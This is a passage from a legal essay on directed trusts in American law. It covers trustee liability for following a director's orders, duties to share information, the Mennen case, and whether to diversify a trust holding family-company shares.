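Suppose that, some years after Ruth's death, her trust owns a warehouse worth $1 million. The investment director signs an order to sell it to his wife for $600,000. The order meets the deed's formal requirements, and the deed lets him decide what to sell. The trust officer knows who the buyer is and has a recent appraisal in the file. The trust company makes the sale anyway, and the trust loses $400,000.

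If the investment director is a fiduciary, he is plainly liable, because a trustee in his position could not sell trust property cheaply to his own wife. Whether the trust company is also liable depends on the state. Four rules are in use:

| Rule | Where it applies | Is the trust company liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, former section 808(b) | States that have kept it | Yes, because it knew of a serious breach |
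| No duty | Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire, South Dakota | No, if courts read the statutes literally |
| Willful misconduct | Delaware, and most states with the Uniform Act | Disputed |
| Fraud or collusion | Michigan | Probably not, unless it helped to bring about the order |

Earlier law was stricter than all of these rules. The second edition of the Restatement of Trusts (1959), an influential summary of American trust law, required a trustee to obey a director unless the order broke the terms of the trust or the director's own fiduciary duty. This exception applied whatever the trustee knew, so a trustee could be liable for a breach it had no means of discovering. The third edition (2007) limited the exception to breaches that the trustee knew about or had reason to suspect. Under that version, the trust company would be at risk even without an appraisal if the buyer had the director's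 surname and the price looked low.

### Knowing of a serious breach

Section 808(b) of the Uniform Trust Code narrowed the exception further. A trustee had to obey unless the order was "manifestly contrary to the terms of the trust" or the trustee knew that it would be a serious breach of the director's fiduciary duty. The warehouse sale meets the second condition, so the trust company has no duty to obey, and its ordinary duties as trustee forbid the sale. If the officer had not recognized the buyer or known the warehouse's value, the trust company would not have been liable.

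The Code's drafters described this as minimal oversight. Nenno disagrees, reporting that investment and trust officers told him it would be far harder to review another person's decisions than to make them. His employer, Wilmington Trust Company, acts as a directed trustee and has an interest in a lenient rule. His objection also fits the wording badly, because the section requires actual knowledge of a serious breach, which an officer who never investigates will rarely have. The trust companies' better argument is that they cannot predict when a court will infer knowledge from documents in their files.

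Legislatures have mostly sided with the trust companies. Morley and Sitkoff found that no state with a specific directed trust statute had chosen the standard in section 808(b). The Uniform Law Commission removed the section from the Code in 2018 and replaced it with a reference to the Uniform Directed Trust Act. In 2020 Nenno counted 14 jurisdictions with statutes still based on it, but Florida has since moved to the Uniform Act. New Jersey's version is stricter than the original because it covers any breach of fiduciary duty that the trustee knows about.

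### No duty at all

Statutes in Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota free a directed trustee from liability for losses that result from following a direction. Alaska's statute applies "regardless of the information available to the trustee", so it protects even a trustee who has evidence that the direction is a mistake. South Dakota's also covers losses from directions that exceed the director's authority, which a trustee under the Uniform Act must refuse to follow. Anyone who sues a South Dakota trustee over a direction must also prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

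Supporters of these statutes argue that whoever holds a power should bear the duty that goes with it. Ruth could have made the investment director her sole trustee, in which case the trust company would have had no duties at all. On this view, the beneficiaries lose nothing if she gives him the same responsibility under another title. Opponents reply that she did appoint a trust company as trustee, and that traditional trust law requires every trustee to be accountable to the beneficiaries in some way. The supporters' argument also assumes that the director has a trustee's full duties, which is not true in every state with a no-duty rule.

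The drafters of the Uniform Act also doubted that judges would accept a trustee with no responsibility, and feared that courts would invent duties case by case, as a Virginia court did in *Rollins*. Morley and Sitkoff also cite *Jo Ann Howard and Associates v. Cassity* (2017), in which a federal appeal court held that a trustee always has a duty to ensure prudent investment, even though the statute purported to relieve the trustee of all liability for an adviser's investment decisions. A trust company that relies on a no-duty statute may therefore have less protection than it expects. Nenno similarly criticizes the South Dakota, Alaska and Nevada statutes because a court will have to devise its own standard when a trustee is clearly at fault.

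### Willful misconduct by the trustee

Under section 9(b) of the Uniform Act, a trustee must not comply with a direction to the extent that by complying it "would engage in willful misconduct". Delaware, which adopted the willful misconduct standard in 1994, added a definition in 2010. It covers "intentional wrongdoing, not mere negligence, gross negligence or recklessness", and the wrongdoing must be malicious or "designed to defraud or seek an unconscionable advantage". The Uniform Act's drafters left the term undefined because they had found many definitions in use and wanted judges to work out the meaning as cases arose.

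Lawyers disagree about whether the trust company commits willful misconduct by selling the warehouse. Nenno quotes Jane Ditelberg, who considers a sale to a director's spouse under the Illinois and Delaware statutes and concludes that the trustee should carry it out. In her view, a trustee commits misconduct in how it carries out the order, for example by deliberately selling the wrong asset. A bad price is the director's misconduct, and he alone should answer for it. Nenno relies on her analysis when he calls the Uniform Act's approach unsatisfactory, because he thinks the Act may require a trustee to examine the order itself.

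On the opposing view, a trustee that knowingly transfers a $1 million building for $600,000 so that the director's wife can profit has itself done wrong. The wording of section 9(b) supports this view, because complying with the order can be the misconduct. The drafters' purpose also supports it, since Morley and Sitkoff use a bargain sale to a director's spouse to show how the willful misconduct standard differs from the no-duty statutes. If Ditelberg's reading applied to the Uniform Act, the two rules would give the same result for that sale. We think a trustee with clear knowledge should be liable under the Uniform Act.

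Delaware's wording leaves the trust company more room to defend itself. Its officer could say that he did not intend to defraud anyone and was only following an order. The beneficiaries would reply that a sale to the director's wife at 60 percent of the appraised value has no other apparent purpose, and that an unconscionable advantage need not go to the trustee. The Delaware cases discussed by Nenno and by Ferges and colleagues do not settle the point. In *Duemler* (2004), the Court of Chancery protected a directed trustee under the statute, but the dispute concerned an investment adviser who had failed to respond to an exchange offer.

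The standard also limits the trustee's freedom to refuse. If the investment director ordered an honest but foolish sale at $900,000, the Uniform Act would require the trust company to carry it out, and the company could be liable for any loss caused by refusing. The disagreement over bargain sales should at least make it easier for a trustee to show the reasonable doubt it needs to ask a court for instructions.

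Delaware's statute doesn't expressly give trustees a right to petition the court, but they can do so under general law. In *Fischberg* (2007), a protector told the trustee to send the trust's assets to an offshore account for the settlor's wife. The couple faced indictment for healthcare fraud, and the funds allegedly came from crime. The trustee petitioned the court instead of paying, and the court found the trustee not liable for failing to follow the direction.

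Delaware applies a different standard when a trustee makes the decisions but needs an adviser's consent. If the trustee does not act because the adviser refuses, it is liable only for willful misconduct or gross negligence. A trust company could therefore be liable for gross negligence in accepting an adviser's refusal, but not in carrying out an adviser's order.

### Fraud or collusion

Michigan enacted the Uniform Act in 2019 but replaced the willful misconduct standard. Greenleaf Trust's *Directed Trusts* explains that a directed trustee there is liable for following a direction only if the trustee itself engaged in fraud or collusion. The warehouse sale was the director's idea, and the trust company did nothing to bring it about. Knowing of the fraud would probably not be enough to make the trust company liable, although the beneficiaries could argue that going along with an obvious fraud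 is collusion. If the trust officer had suggested the sale in return for a share of the profit, the trust company would be liable.

This rule imposes almost no duty on the trustee, but Michigan requires every trust director to serve as a fiduciary, and the deed cannot remove that requirement. The beneficiaries can therefore always sue the director for disloyalty. New Hampshire similarly imposes no duty on the trustee and a mandatory duty of good faith on the director. Both arrangements protect the beneficiaries only if the director can pay damages.

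### Trusts in which neither party owes a full duty

A more serious problem arises if the director is not a fiduciary and the trustee has little or no liability for following the director's instructions. Ferges and colleagues ask whether such an arrangement is really a trust at all. Greenleaf Trust, a Michigan trust company, suggests that Delaware law apparently allows a directed trust in which neither the trustee nor the director owes fiduciary duties to the beneficiaries.

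Under Delaware Code's *§ 3313. Advisers* (2022), a person with authority to direct, approve or veto a trustee's decisions is a fiduciary, but the deed can provide that an adviser or protector acts in a nonfiduciary capacity. The current Delaware Code still reflects this choice by defining "fiduciary" to include advisers and protectors only when they act in a fiduciary capacity. The Delaware General Assembly's 1994 *An Act to Amend Chapter 33, Title 12 Relating to Investment Advisers* already let a deed remove the fiduciary status of advisers who directed investments.

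A Delaware trustee remains liable for willful misconduct when it follows a direction, and the deed cannot excuse this. The trustee also keeps its ordinary duties over administration. A Delaware deed can therefore leave neither the director nor the trustee with a full duty over investments, but it cannot free the trustee of all duties. Morley and Sitkoff point out that the director who makes a decision can have less duty than the trustee who carries it out, an odd result that they suspect the legislature did not intend.

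The trustee's remaining duty may give the beneficiaries little protection when the director has no duty. If Ruth's deed made the investment director a nonfiduciary, the beneficiaries could no longer claim that he was disloyal in selling the warehouse to his wife. The trust company could argue that it had not taken part in any breach, because the director had no duty to breach. The beneficiaries would also find it harder to recover the building from the wife. Normally a buyer who knows of a breach of trust takes the property subject to the beneficiaries' claims, but here the beneficiaries would first have to prove a breach.

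The beneficiaries' best argument would be that a power to choose investments does not include a power to make gifts to one's family. If a court agreed, the order would fall outside the director's authority and the trust company could not rely on it. *Mount* does not rule out this argument, since a protector can be free of fiduciary duties and still misuse a power. But a beneficiary would have to win that argument in court, whereas under the Uniform Act she could point to the director's duty of loyalty.

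The same problem would have arisen under section 808(b). The second part of its exception applied only if the director breached a fiduciary duty, and the Code's drafters accepted that a settlor could release him from the fiduciary standard. A trustee that knew everything about the warehouse sale could then have refused the order only if it was manifestly contrary to the terms of the trust.

The gap may be wider in Nevada than in Delaware. Nenno's account of the Nevada statutes shows that a deed can provide that an investment adviser is not a fiduciary, and that a trustee is not liable for losses from following an adviser's direction. Taken literally, these provisions together would leave the beneficiaries with no fiduciary claim against anyone over the warehouse. A court might resist that result, partly because another section defines an investment adviser as "a fiduciary".

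South Dakota's legislature guarded against leaving no fiduciary responsible for investments. A deed can make some investment advisers nonfiduciaries only if at least one fiduciary still exercises an adviser's authority over the investment. That fiduciary is responsible for willful misconduct or gross negligence in selecting or monitoring the others. The safeguard does not cover a protector's other powers. If a protector cuts a grandchild's share and directs the trust company to pay the other beneficiaries more, by default she is not a fiduciary, and the trust company is not liable for losses from following her direction. This gap can arise in South Dakota because the deed is silent, whereas in Delaware the deed must contain an exemption to produce it.

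Ferges and colleagues advise lawyers in no-duty states to consider adding a willful misconduct standard for the trustee to the deed, particularly when the director is not a fiduciary. A lawyer could instead make the director a fiduciary and leave the trustee's protection unchanged. For a family like the Calders, we would add the standard and also make the director a fiduciary, because the trust company is more likely to be able to pay damages and the director makes the decisions.

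## Sharing information, monitoring, and losses that fall between the parties

Even if Ruth's deed makes the investment director a fiduciary, each officeholder in the Calder trust sees only part of what happens. The trust company needs a value for the Calder shares to complete the tax returns, but the investment director, who sits on the Calder Pumps board, knows far more about that value than the trust company does. He cannot plan sales of the listed securities unless he knows which payments the distribution director has approved. The beneficiaries usually know least, and they bear any loss for which nobody else is liable.

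### What the parties must tell each other

Trust law traditionally required a trustee to share information with a co-trustee but not with any other fiduciary. Morley and Sitkoff found in 2018 that most directed trust statutes had not filled this gap. Delaware and South Dakota had no rule on the subject. Illinois required the director to communicate with the trustee, but not the reverse. Colorado required both to share information in certain circumstances. Calling the director a fiduciary does not solve the problem, because there is no precedent for reading a duty to share information into the word.

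The gap has caused litigation. In *Shelton v. Tamposi* (2013), a New Hampshire trustee who could make payments to beneficiaries sued to make the directors who controlled the investments sell some to raise the cash. The parties also disputed how much the directors had to tell the trustee.

Section 10 of the Uniform Act requires the trustee and each director to give one another information that is reasonably related to the powers or duties of both the giver and the recipient. The giver cannot be expected to have or understand information unrelated to its own job, and the recipient does not need information unrelated to the recipient's job.

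Suppose the investment director puts $6 million of the Calder trust's listed securities into a private fund that charges a 10 percent penalty for withdrawals in the first five years. The penalty is relevant to his power to invest and to the distribution director's power to approve payments, so he must tell her about it. If he does not, and she approves a payment she would otherwise have postponed, the trust company may have to withdraw $500,000 early. He is then liable for the trust's $50,000 loss.

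The distribution director should likewise tell him how much cash the trust will need and when. But if a payment is for a grandchild's medical treatment, she need not tell him the diagnosis.

The parties must share information without waiting to be asked. For example, if the protector amends the administrative terms so that distribution orders can be sent by email, she must tell the trust company and the distribution director at once and answer their reasonable questions about the change. The section does not entitle a director to information that he wants only out of curiosity.

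Section 10 also protects a trustee or director who relies on information another has provided under that section. Suppose the investment director values the Calder shares at $25 million when they are worth $35 million, the trust company uses his figure in a tax return, and the tax authority imposes a $200,000 penalty on the trust. The trust company is not liable for relying on the figure unless doing so was willful misconduct. The investment director is liable if he was careless. The trust company's position would be much weaker if its officer had a written offer of $35 million for the shares on file and knew that the lower figure was false.

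### No duty to watch or warn

A trustee or director who receives information may discover that another is making a mistake. Under section 11(a) of the Act, a trustee has no duty to monitor a director, or to inform or advise a settlor, beneficiary, trustee or director about an instance in which it "might have acted differently than the director". Under section 11(b), directors likewise have no such duties in relation to the trustee or one another.

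The drafters were responding to *Rollins*, a Virginia case in which a trustee took directions on investment. According to Morley and Sitkoff, the court declined to hold the trustee liable for the failure to diversify, but held it liable for failing to advise the beneficiaries of the risk. According to the opinion in *Rollins v. Branch Banking Trust* (2002), the beneficiaries alleged that they had lost $25 million on a stock that had fallen to a twentieth of its highest value, and that the trustee had discussed investment decisions with the people who created the trust but not with them.

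Many states then changed their statutes to relieve trustees of a duty to warn. Morley and Sitkoff call such a duty a possible "backdoor" to the liability that section 9 removes. A trust company that must warn beneficiaries about bad investments first has to decide which investments are bad, a job the settlor gave to someone else. It might also warn about everything to protect itself, and the beneficiaries would soon stop reading the warnings.

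There is still a good argument for a narrower duty. A warning leaves the director's power intact and takes little effort when the trustee already knows about the problem. A trustee required to report only self-dealing it actually knew of would not have to review any investments. The Act contains no such rule, although other duties may sometimes have a similar effect.

Section 11 does not affect a trustee's ordinary duties to report, account and answer reasonable questions. If the investment director concentrates the portfolio, the trust company need not warn anyone that this is risky, but its periodic reports must show the holdings. The Uniform Trust Code also requires a trustee to keep certain beneficiaries informed of the material facts they need to protect their interests. In the warehouse sale, section 11 allows the trust company to keep its opinion of the price to itself, because that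 opinion is advice. But the buyer is married to the investment director, and a beneficiary could argue that the trust company had to disclose that fact. The argument would fail if Ruth's deed canceled the duty to inform and state law allowed it to do so.

A trustee may choose to give a warning. Under section 11(a)(2), writing to the grandchildren once about a risky holding does not oblige a trust company to do so again. Without this rule, a lawyer would probably advise trust officers never to send such warnings.

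Some earlier statutes have gaps that their drafters probably did not intend. Nevada's covers only investments. Alaska's protects a trustee only when it uses its own powers on a director's instructions. It therefore does not protect a trustee who fails to tell beneficiaries that a director has amended the trust, since the director made the amendment alone. It also does not cover a director's failure to act, so Morley and Sitkoff conclude that it would not have protected the trustee in *Rollins*.

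The federal appeal court in *Cassity* resisted a statute that purported to excuse the trustee, and some courts may likewise resist section 11, perhaps by reading it narrowly. The Act gives them less reason to do so than the statute in *Cassity* did, because it makes the director a full fiduciary and keeps the trustee liable for its own willful misconduct.

### The protector as a source of help

The protector is the person best placed to act on a warning in the Calder trust, because she can dismiss the investment director. However, the Act may not entitle her to the information she would need. Section 10 covers information related to a director's powers, but section 5 excludes a power to remove a trustee or trust director from the Act. The trust company must tell the protector about an offer for Calder shares, because a sale needs her consent. It probably does not have to tell her that the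 investment director has sold a warehouse to his wife, because that matters mainly to her power to dismiss him. Ruth's lawyer can fix this with a clause requiring the trust company to send the protector its accounts and to report any transaction between the trust and a director or a director's family.

A protector who discovers a loss also needs a way to recover the money. In *Schwartz v. Wellin*, the protector had no standing to sue. The Uniform Act only partly solves this problem, because it lets a director go to court only when that is appropriate to a power she holds. If the trust company sold Calder shares without asking for the protector's consent, she could sue over the sale, because it bypassed her power. If it overcharged the trust for tax returns, she probably could not, because she has no power over its fees.

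She would then have to dismiss the trust company and appoint a successor, which could claim the overcharge from its predecessor. This can work well for a large loss, but for a small one, moving $50 million of assets to a new trustee could cost more than the amount at stake. The protector cannot use this route against the investment director, since replacing him does not give his successor a claim for past losses. A beneficiary would usually have to sue him, unless the trust company chose to do so.

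### The Mennen loss

Litigation over a Delaware trust shows what can happen when one party makes the decisions and another keeps the records. The facts come mainly from Abigail LeGrow, who heard the case as a Master in Chancery, and from a 2017 summary by Morris, Nichols, Arsht & Tunnell, the law firm that had represented the trust company. A Master in Chancery conducts trials and recommends a decision to a judge.

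George S. Mennen created four trusts on the same day in 1970, one for each of his children and their descendants. *Mennen v. Wilmington Trust Company* (LeGrow, 2015) describes them as having identical terms, nearly identical assets and, at first, the same trustees. All four held shares in the family's business, the Mennen Company. Wilmington Trust Company was the corporate trustee, with an individual as co-trustee. In 1975 George's son Jeff became the individual trustee of his brother John's trust. Owen Roberts became the individual trustee of Jeff's own trust.

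Under the trust agreement, Wilmington Trust used certain investment powers only at the direction of Jeff, the individual trustee. The court treated Jeff as an "adviser" under Delaware's directed trust statute, although he was also a trustee. The Uniform Act would not call him a trust director, but its section on co-trustees would allow the same division of responsibility.

After the family sold the Mennen Company in 1992, the trusts had cash to invest. The beneficiaries of John's trust alleged that Jeff used it to fund young companies that his friends had founded or managed and whose boards he sat on. According to Morris Nichols' *Mennen Development* (2017), they claimed that the trust had fallen from more than $100 million to $25 million over about 20 years.

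Jeff could not do the same with his own trust, because he had no power over its investments. He sometimes tried to influence Roberts but failed. The two trusts had the same terms and the same corporate trustee, so the obvious difference was who held the investment power. One family is not a controlled comparison, but the case suggests that Wilmington Trust's presence protected neither trust from a bad investment director.

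John was an adult, and he received monthly or quarterly statements showing all but one of the investments later in dispute. But LeGrow found that John judged his brother Jeff by whether the monthly payments arrived, and that he depended on Jeff so heavily, emotionally and financially, that he could not act against him. Jeff had also deliberately obscured the true value of the investments, so John could not learn everything from the statements.

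Wilmington Trust eventually asked the court to remove Jeff and to give it access to investment information that he was allegedly withholding. Morris Nichols attributes this to the company's growing concern that the beneficiaries would sue. They sued both trustees in March 2013. It mattered that the Delaware statute did not address sharing information, because Section 10 of the Uniform Act would have given a directed trustee an express right to information related to its own duties years before it needed to ask a court.

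Jeff argued that the claims were too late because almost all the investments were more than three years old and John had known of them. The time limit did not run against John's children while they were minors, and one daughter had turned 18 only in September 2010. Jeff replied that John could represent his children, so his knowledge counted against them. Delaware law allows this only if the parent has no material conflict of interest with the child. LeGrow held that John had one, since he wanted income now and had shown little interest in the trust's long-term value. The claims survived largely because some of the beneficiaries were young, although a beneficiary's youth usually helps trustees escape scrutiny.

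The trust agreement excused Jeff from liability if he acted in good faith, and it waived the usual duty to diversify. LeGrow found that he had acted in bad faith. He claimed to have done extensive research on the companies, but he kept no record of it, so she presumed he had done none.

### Collecting the judgment

LeGrow's draft report of December 2014 recommended a judgment of $72.4 million against Jeff, plus interest. Her final report in April 2015 raised it to $97.0 million plus interest. In December 2015 the Court of Chancery entered final judgment for $86.6 million, after interest and set-offs, plus $18,387.50 for each day until payment. If Jeff paid nothing, the daily interest had reached about $10 million by June 2017, when the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Mennen v. Fiduciary Trust International of Delaware* (Seitz, 2017).

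Most of Jeff's wealth was in the trust his father had created for him. That trust had a spendthrift clause, which prevents a beneficiary from transferring his interest and prevents his creditors from seizing it. A Delaware statute makes such clauses enforceable, with few exceptions. The beneficiaries of John's trust offered several reasons why the clause should not stop them:

- They were not ordinary creditors. Delaware's Supreme Court had held in 1973 that a wife seeking support is not a "creditor" under the statute, and they argued that relatives harmed by a disloyal trustee should have the same treatment.
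- Public policy required an exception for victims of wrongdoing, who never agreed to extend credit.
- The third Restatement of Trusts suggests in a comment that courts may refuse to protect someone who persistently harms others.
- Under the older doctrine of impoundment, a trustee who is also a beneficiary can lose his share of the trust to the beneficiaries he has wronged.

LeGrow rejected all of them. She reasoned that a husband's duty to support his wife exists before any judgment, whereas the claim against Jeff became a debt like any other once the court ruled. Two earlier Delaware decisions had refused to make an exception for victims of wrongdoing, and the legislature had since amended the statute several times without adding one. The Restatement comment cited no case that had applied it.

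Impoundment was the plaintiffs' strongest argument, because it rests on what a settlor would probably have wanted. Few settlors would want a son to ruin his brother's trust and keep his own intact. But the doctrine applies to a wrongdoer who shares a trust with his victims, and LeGrow declined to extend it to a separate trust, at least where that trust had other, innocent current beneficiaries. She said she sympathized with the plaintiffs but thought only the legislature could change the rule.

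The Court of Chancery at first refused to consider the plaintiffs' objections to LeGrow's ruling because it applied the three-day deadline for expedited cases, and they had filed after ten days. In October 2016, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Mennen v. Fiduciary Trust International of Delaware* that the normal eleven-day deadline applied, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the objections. In *Mennen v. Wilmington Trust Company* (2017), the Court of Chancery adopted LeGrow's analysis, noting that one of the issues appeared to be new nationwide. The Supreme Court affirmed in May 2017 (Seitz, 2017).

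The beneficiaries therefore had a very large judgment against a man whose main asset they could not reach. Wilmington Trust, the other defendant, had settled just before trial for an undisclosed amount, so the total they recovered is not public. Because of the settlement, no court decided the most useful legal question, which was whether a directed trustee that holds the assets and sends out the statements for 20 years is liable when the director empties the trust.

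A settlor can reduce the risk of an uncollectible judgment. If Ruth had made her son the investment director, her deed could have provided that his trust income would be used to repay any loss he caused through disloyalty. Her lawyer would need to check that the state's spendthrift law allows this, since LeGrow doubted whether Delaware allows such impoundment at all. For a director who is not a beneficiary, the deed could require insurance or a bond. Insurance would help mainly with careless mistakes, because policies normally exclude deliberate dishonesty.

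### Who pays in the Calder trust

The same questions apply to possible losses in Ruth's trust. Suppose the state has adopted the Uniform Act, the deed does not excuse anyone's carelessness, the trust company is solvent, and the investment director has $1 million that a creditor could reach. Each loss below is a separate case.

| Loss to the trust | Who decided | Who knew | Who is liable | Who can pay |
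|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000, because an order to buy shares took three weeks | Trust company | Trust company | Trust company | Trust company, in full |
| $50,000 penalty for withdrawing early from a private fund | Distribution director, without knowing of the penalty | Investment director | Investment director | Investment director, in full |
| $200,000 tax penalty on a wrong valuation | Investment director | Perhaps nobody | Investment director, if careless | Investment director, in full |
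| $400,000 on the warehouse sold to the director's wife | Investment director | Trust company | Investment director; trust company disputed | Investment director; his wife, by returning the building; trust company, if liable |
| $2 million on one speculative stock | Investment director | Trust company, from its own records | Investment director, if imprudent | Investment director, up to $1 million |
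| $17.5 million, when Calder Pumps loses half its value and nobody sells | Investment director, by doing nothing | Investment director and probably the trust company | Investment director, unless the deed protects a decision to keep the shares | Investment director, up to $1 million |

The rules work well for the first three losses because the person at fault is easy to identify and can pay. The warehouse sale is harder, but the beneficiaries have several people to pursue and an asset to recover.

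The last two losses are the largest, and the beneficiaries could recover at most half of one and about 6 percent of the other. The trust company could see both from its own records, but it had no duty to act on them or to warn anyone. In the last case, the protector cannot help much either, because she can refuse consent to a sale but cannot order one. She could have dismissed the investment director if she had found out in time and been willing to act, but she had no duty to look.

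The beneficiaries would also have to work out whom to sue. An account might list the speculative stock without showing who chose it. A beneficiary who complained to the trust company might learn that the investment director made the decision, while the director might blame figures he received from the trust company, and both could be right. Working out who was responsible takes documents and lawyers, and a beneficiary already has little incentive to sue when the others would share the benefit.

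### Whether splitting adds to the total duty

The official comments to the Uniform Act argue that beneficiaries of a directed trust are owed more duty in total than beneficiaries of an ordinary trust, contrary to the charge that directed trusts dilute responsibility. The director has all the duties that a trustee would have in using the same power, and the trustee also has a duty to avoid willful misconduct.

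This is right about the number of duties owed, if the comparison is with a single trustee. In every row of the table, someone whom a court would hold to a trustee's standard is liable. In the warehouse row, the beneficiaries may have two people to sue instead of one. The argument depends on the director being a fiduciary, so it does not apply in states where the deed can remove the director's fiduciary duty.

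It is weaker if the alternative is two co-trustees, who traditionally must guard against each other's breaches. A co-trustee who saw $5 million go into one speculative stock would have had to do more than record the purchase. Section 11 removes that duty to watch, and nothing in the Act replaces it.

The argument also leaves out how much the beneficiaries can recover. If the trust company had been sole trustee and had bought the speculative stock imprudently, they could have recovered the full $2 million. Under Ruth's deed they are owed an extra duty but end up with $1 million less. Moving the duty of prudence from a trust company to a retired finance chief is therefore a loss for them, even though the duty itself has not changed.

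Ruth might not have been able to appoint the trust company as sole trustee. Ferges and colleagues note that corporate trustees may be reluctant to accept a trust that holds shares in a family company, because they worry about their duty to diversify and about being sued. If the trust company had refused, Ruth might have made the finance chief her sole trustee. The beneficiaries would then have had the same $1 million to recover from, and nobody else would have held the assets or kept the accounts. The directed trust is clearly safer than that arrangement, because the finance chief cannot simply transfer the shares to himself.

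The split therefore hurts the beneficiaries most when a solvent trust company would have taken on the whole job, and little when the realistic alternative was one individual. In either case, Ruth can improve their position by having someone independent of the investment director receive the accounts. Sending the accounts to a beneficiary is not enough if he relies on the person whose decisions he would have to question, as John Mennen did.

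## Directing a trust to keep a family company's shares

If Calder Pumps collapsed, the beneficiaries could recover the loss only from someone who had a duty to sell the shares. Trust law normally imposes that duty, but settlors who own a family company usually try to remove it, with mixed success.

### The duty to diversify and why families waive it

Section 3 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model statute that most American states have adopted, requires a trustee to diversify unless it reasonably decides that "special circumstances" justify keeping a concentrated holding. The drafters' comment, which Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021) reprints, bases the rule on the difference between risks that earn investors a higher expected return and risks that don't. A start-up has to offer a higher expected return than a mature company to attract buyers for its shares, but investors earn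 nothing extra for owning too few companies. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 hurt international oil companies and helped domestic oil and coal producers, so a person who owned only the international companies took a loss that a broader portfolio would have partly offset.

The comment accepts that a trustee may sometimes keep a large holding. The tax on selling shares that the settlor bought cheaply may cost more than diversifying is worth, and Archer's *Challenges for Probate Judges* also treats this as the common example. The wish to keep a family business can also override the duty to diversify. Families want control of a company like Calder Pumps because whoever has most of the votes chooses the board, which decides who runs the factory and whether it stays open. Some families are simply attached to the business. Their attachment has some legal weight, since Maine's version of the Act lists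 an asset's "special relationship or special value" to a beneficiary among the factors for a trustee to consider.

A trustee can rely on these reasons even if the deed is silent, but it may have to defend its judgment in court years later. *Family Farms and the Prudent Investor Rule* (2010) describes the same problem for a trust whose main asset is a farm. The trustee needs to know whether it must sell, may sell or must not sell, and the beneficiaries may disagree, especially if only some of them receive the income.

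### What concentration does to the likely outcome

The price of a single company's shares usually swings more than the value of a broad portfolio, and large swings slow long-run growth. If a holding gains 40 percent one year and loses 40 percent the next, its average return is zero, but $100 has become $84. With a gain and loss of 16 percent, $100 becomes $97.44. A standard approximation is that median growth equals the average return minus half the variance, which is the square of volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns).

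Suppose the $35 million of Calder shares and a broad portfolio of the same value both have an average return of 8 percent a year, and all the earnings stay invested for 20 years. The shares have a volatility of 40 percent and the portfolio 16 percent. For the shares, half of 0.40² is 0.08, which cancels the entire 8 percent. For the portfolio, half of 0.16² is 0.0128, which leaves growth of 6.72 percent. With continuous compounding and the usual bell-curve assumption about growth rates, the results are:

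| | Calder shares (40% volatility) | Broad portfolio (16% volatility) |
|---|---|---|
| Median value after 20 years | $35 million | $134 million |
| Expected value after 20 years | $173 million | $173 million |
| Chance of ending below $35 million | 50% | 3% |
| Chance of reaching the expected value | 19% | 36% |

The expected values are equal because a small chance of enormous success raises the average for the single company. Ruth's grandchildren will get only one outcome from Calder Pumps, so the median is a better guide to what they are likely to receive. The volatilities are assumptions because nobody can observe the true figure for a company whose shares have no market price. The actual sums would also be smaller because the trust pays its income to Ruth's children.

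Hendrik Bessembinder's *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018) found that four out of seven listed American common stocks since 1926 had returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. The best-performing 4 percent of companies accounted for all of the market's net gain over bills. The data do not cover unlisted family companies, but there is no obvious reason to expect their returns to be less uneven.

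Tax makes selling less attractive. In one New York case discussed below, the judge calculated that selling $4.13 million of old Kodak shares in 1974 would have cost $1.40 million in tax, or 34 percent. If the Calder trust paid tax at that rate, it would have $23.1 million left to reinvest. The median after 20 years would be about $89 million, still far above $35 million, but the expected value would fall from $173 million to $114 million. Selling therefore makes a good result much more likely but lowers the average result, and a family could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that. The tax may be much lower if Ruth arranged the gift so that the shares' tax basis was reset at her death.

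### Trustees who kept the shares without a waiver

New York courts have decided several cases about trustees and executors who kept Kodak or IBM stock. In *Estate of Janes*, reported on vLex, a bank acting as executor kept an estate's Kodak shares through the fall of 1973. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Trusts and Estates Law Section Newsletter* (2006), the bank argued that it could not be liable for keeping a blue-chip stock that had no defect of its own. The state's highest court disagreed and asked whether keeping so much of one stock was prudent in all the circumstances. It held that the bank should have sold 95 percent of the shares about a month after its appointment.

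The trial judge in *Janes* awarded what the money would have earned in the bank's own diversified fund, but the appeal courts rejected that measure. Benjamin, Smith and Kazazian (2005) explain in *Calculating Damages Over Mismanaged Assets* that the court takes the value of the shares on the day the trustee should have sold them and subtracts the eventual sale proceeds, or the current value if the trustee still holds them. The court may add interest. A beneficiary who wins therefore may not recover the growth that a diversified trust would have had.

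In a later Kodak case, the trial judge ordered JPMorgan Chase to pay a trust $4,322,412.40 plus interest for keeping a concentration of the shares (New York Courts, *Matter of Hunter*), and the appeal court upheld the order (Counsel Stack, *In re Hunter*). In *Rowe*, a trust had to pay 8 percent a year to charity, about $270,000, but the trustee kept IBM shares that yielded about $57,000. The trustee had hoped to sell the shares after they recovered, but they never recovered. The court ordered the trustee to pay compensation, removed it and denied its commissions.

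Beneficiaries can lose even when a trust's terms do not require the trustee to keep the shares. In a 2015 case, a trustee had sole authority over three trusts that had received Kodak shares, and none of the trusts restricted its investments, according to the opinion on the New York Courts site. The trial judge found against the trustee. New York Appellate Digest's *Trustee Was Not Negligent In Its Management of Three Trusts* reports that the appeal court reversed because the beneficiaries had proved neither a failure to diversify within a reasonable time nor a date from which to calculate the loss.

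### A clause that permits the trustee to keep the shares

Many deeds allow the trustee to retain whatever property the settlor put into the trust. Under the third Restatement of Trusts, such a general permission does not ordinarily remove the duty to diversify. In *Wood v. U.S. Bank* (2005), an Ohio appeal court applied the same rule to a clause that expressly let the trustee keep its own stock. The court pointed out that the settlor could have mentioned diversification but did not. A trust company with only a general permission should therefore expect to justify keeping the shares as if the clause did not exist.

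The Lilly trusts had stronger wording. In January 2002 a court-approved estate plan for Ruth Lilly, a great-grandchild of the drug company's founder, placed about $286 million of Eli Lilly shares in two trusts, with National City Bank as trustee. The deeds let the bank "retain indefinitely" any property it received, and made any investment it kept in good faith proper "despite any resulting risk or lack of diversification". The bank had sold most of the shares by October, but the price had dropped. Two of the charities due to receive the remaining money sued over the delay. The Indianapolis Business Journal put the decline they complained of at $102 million for the year.

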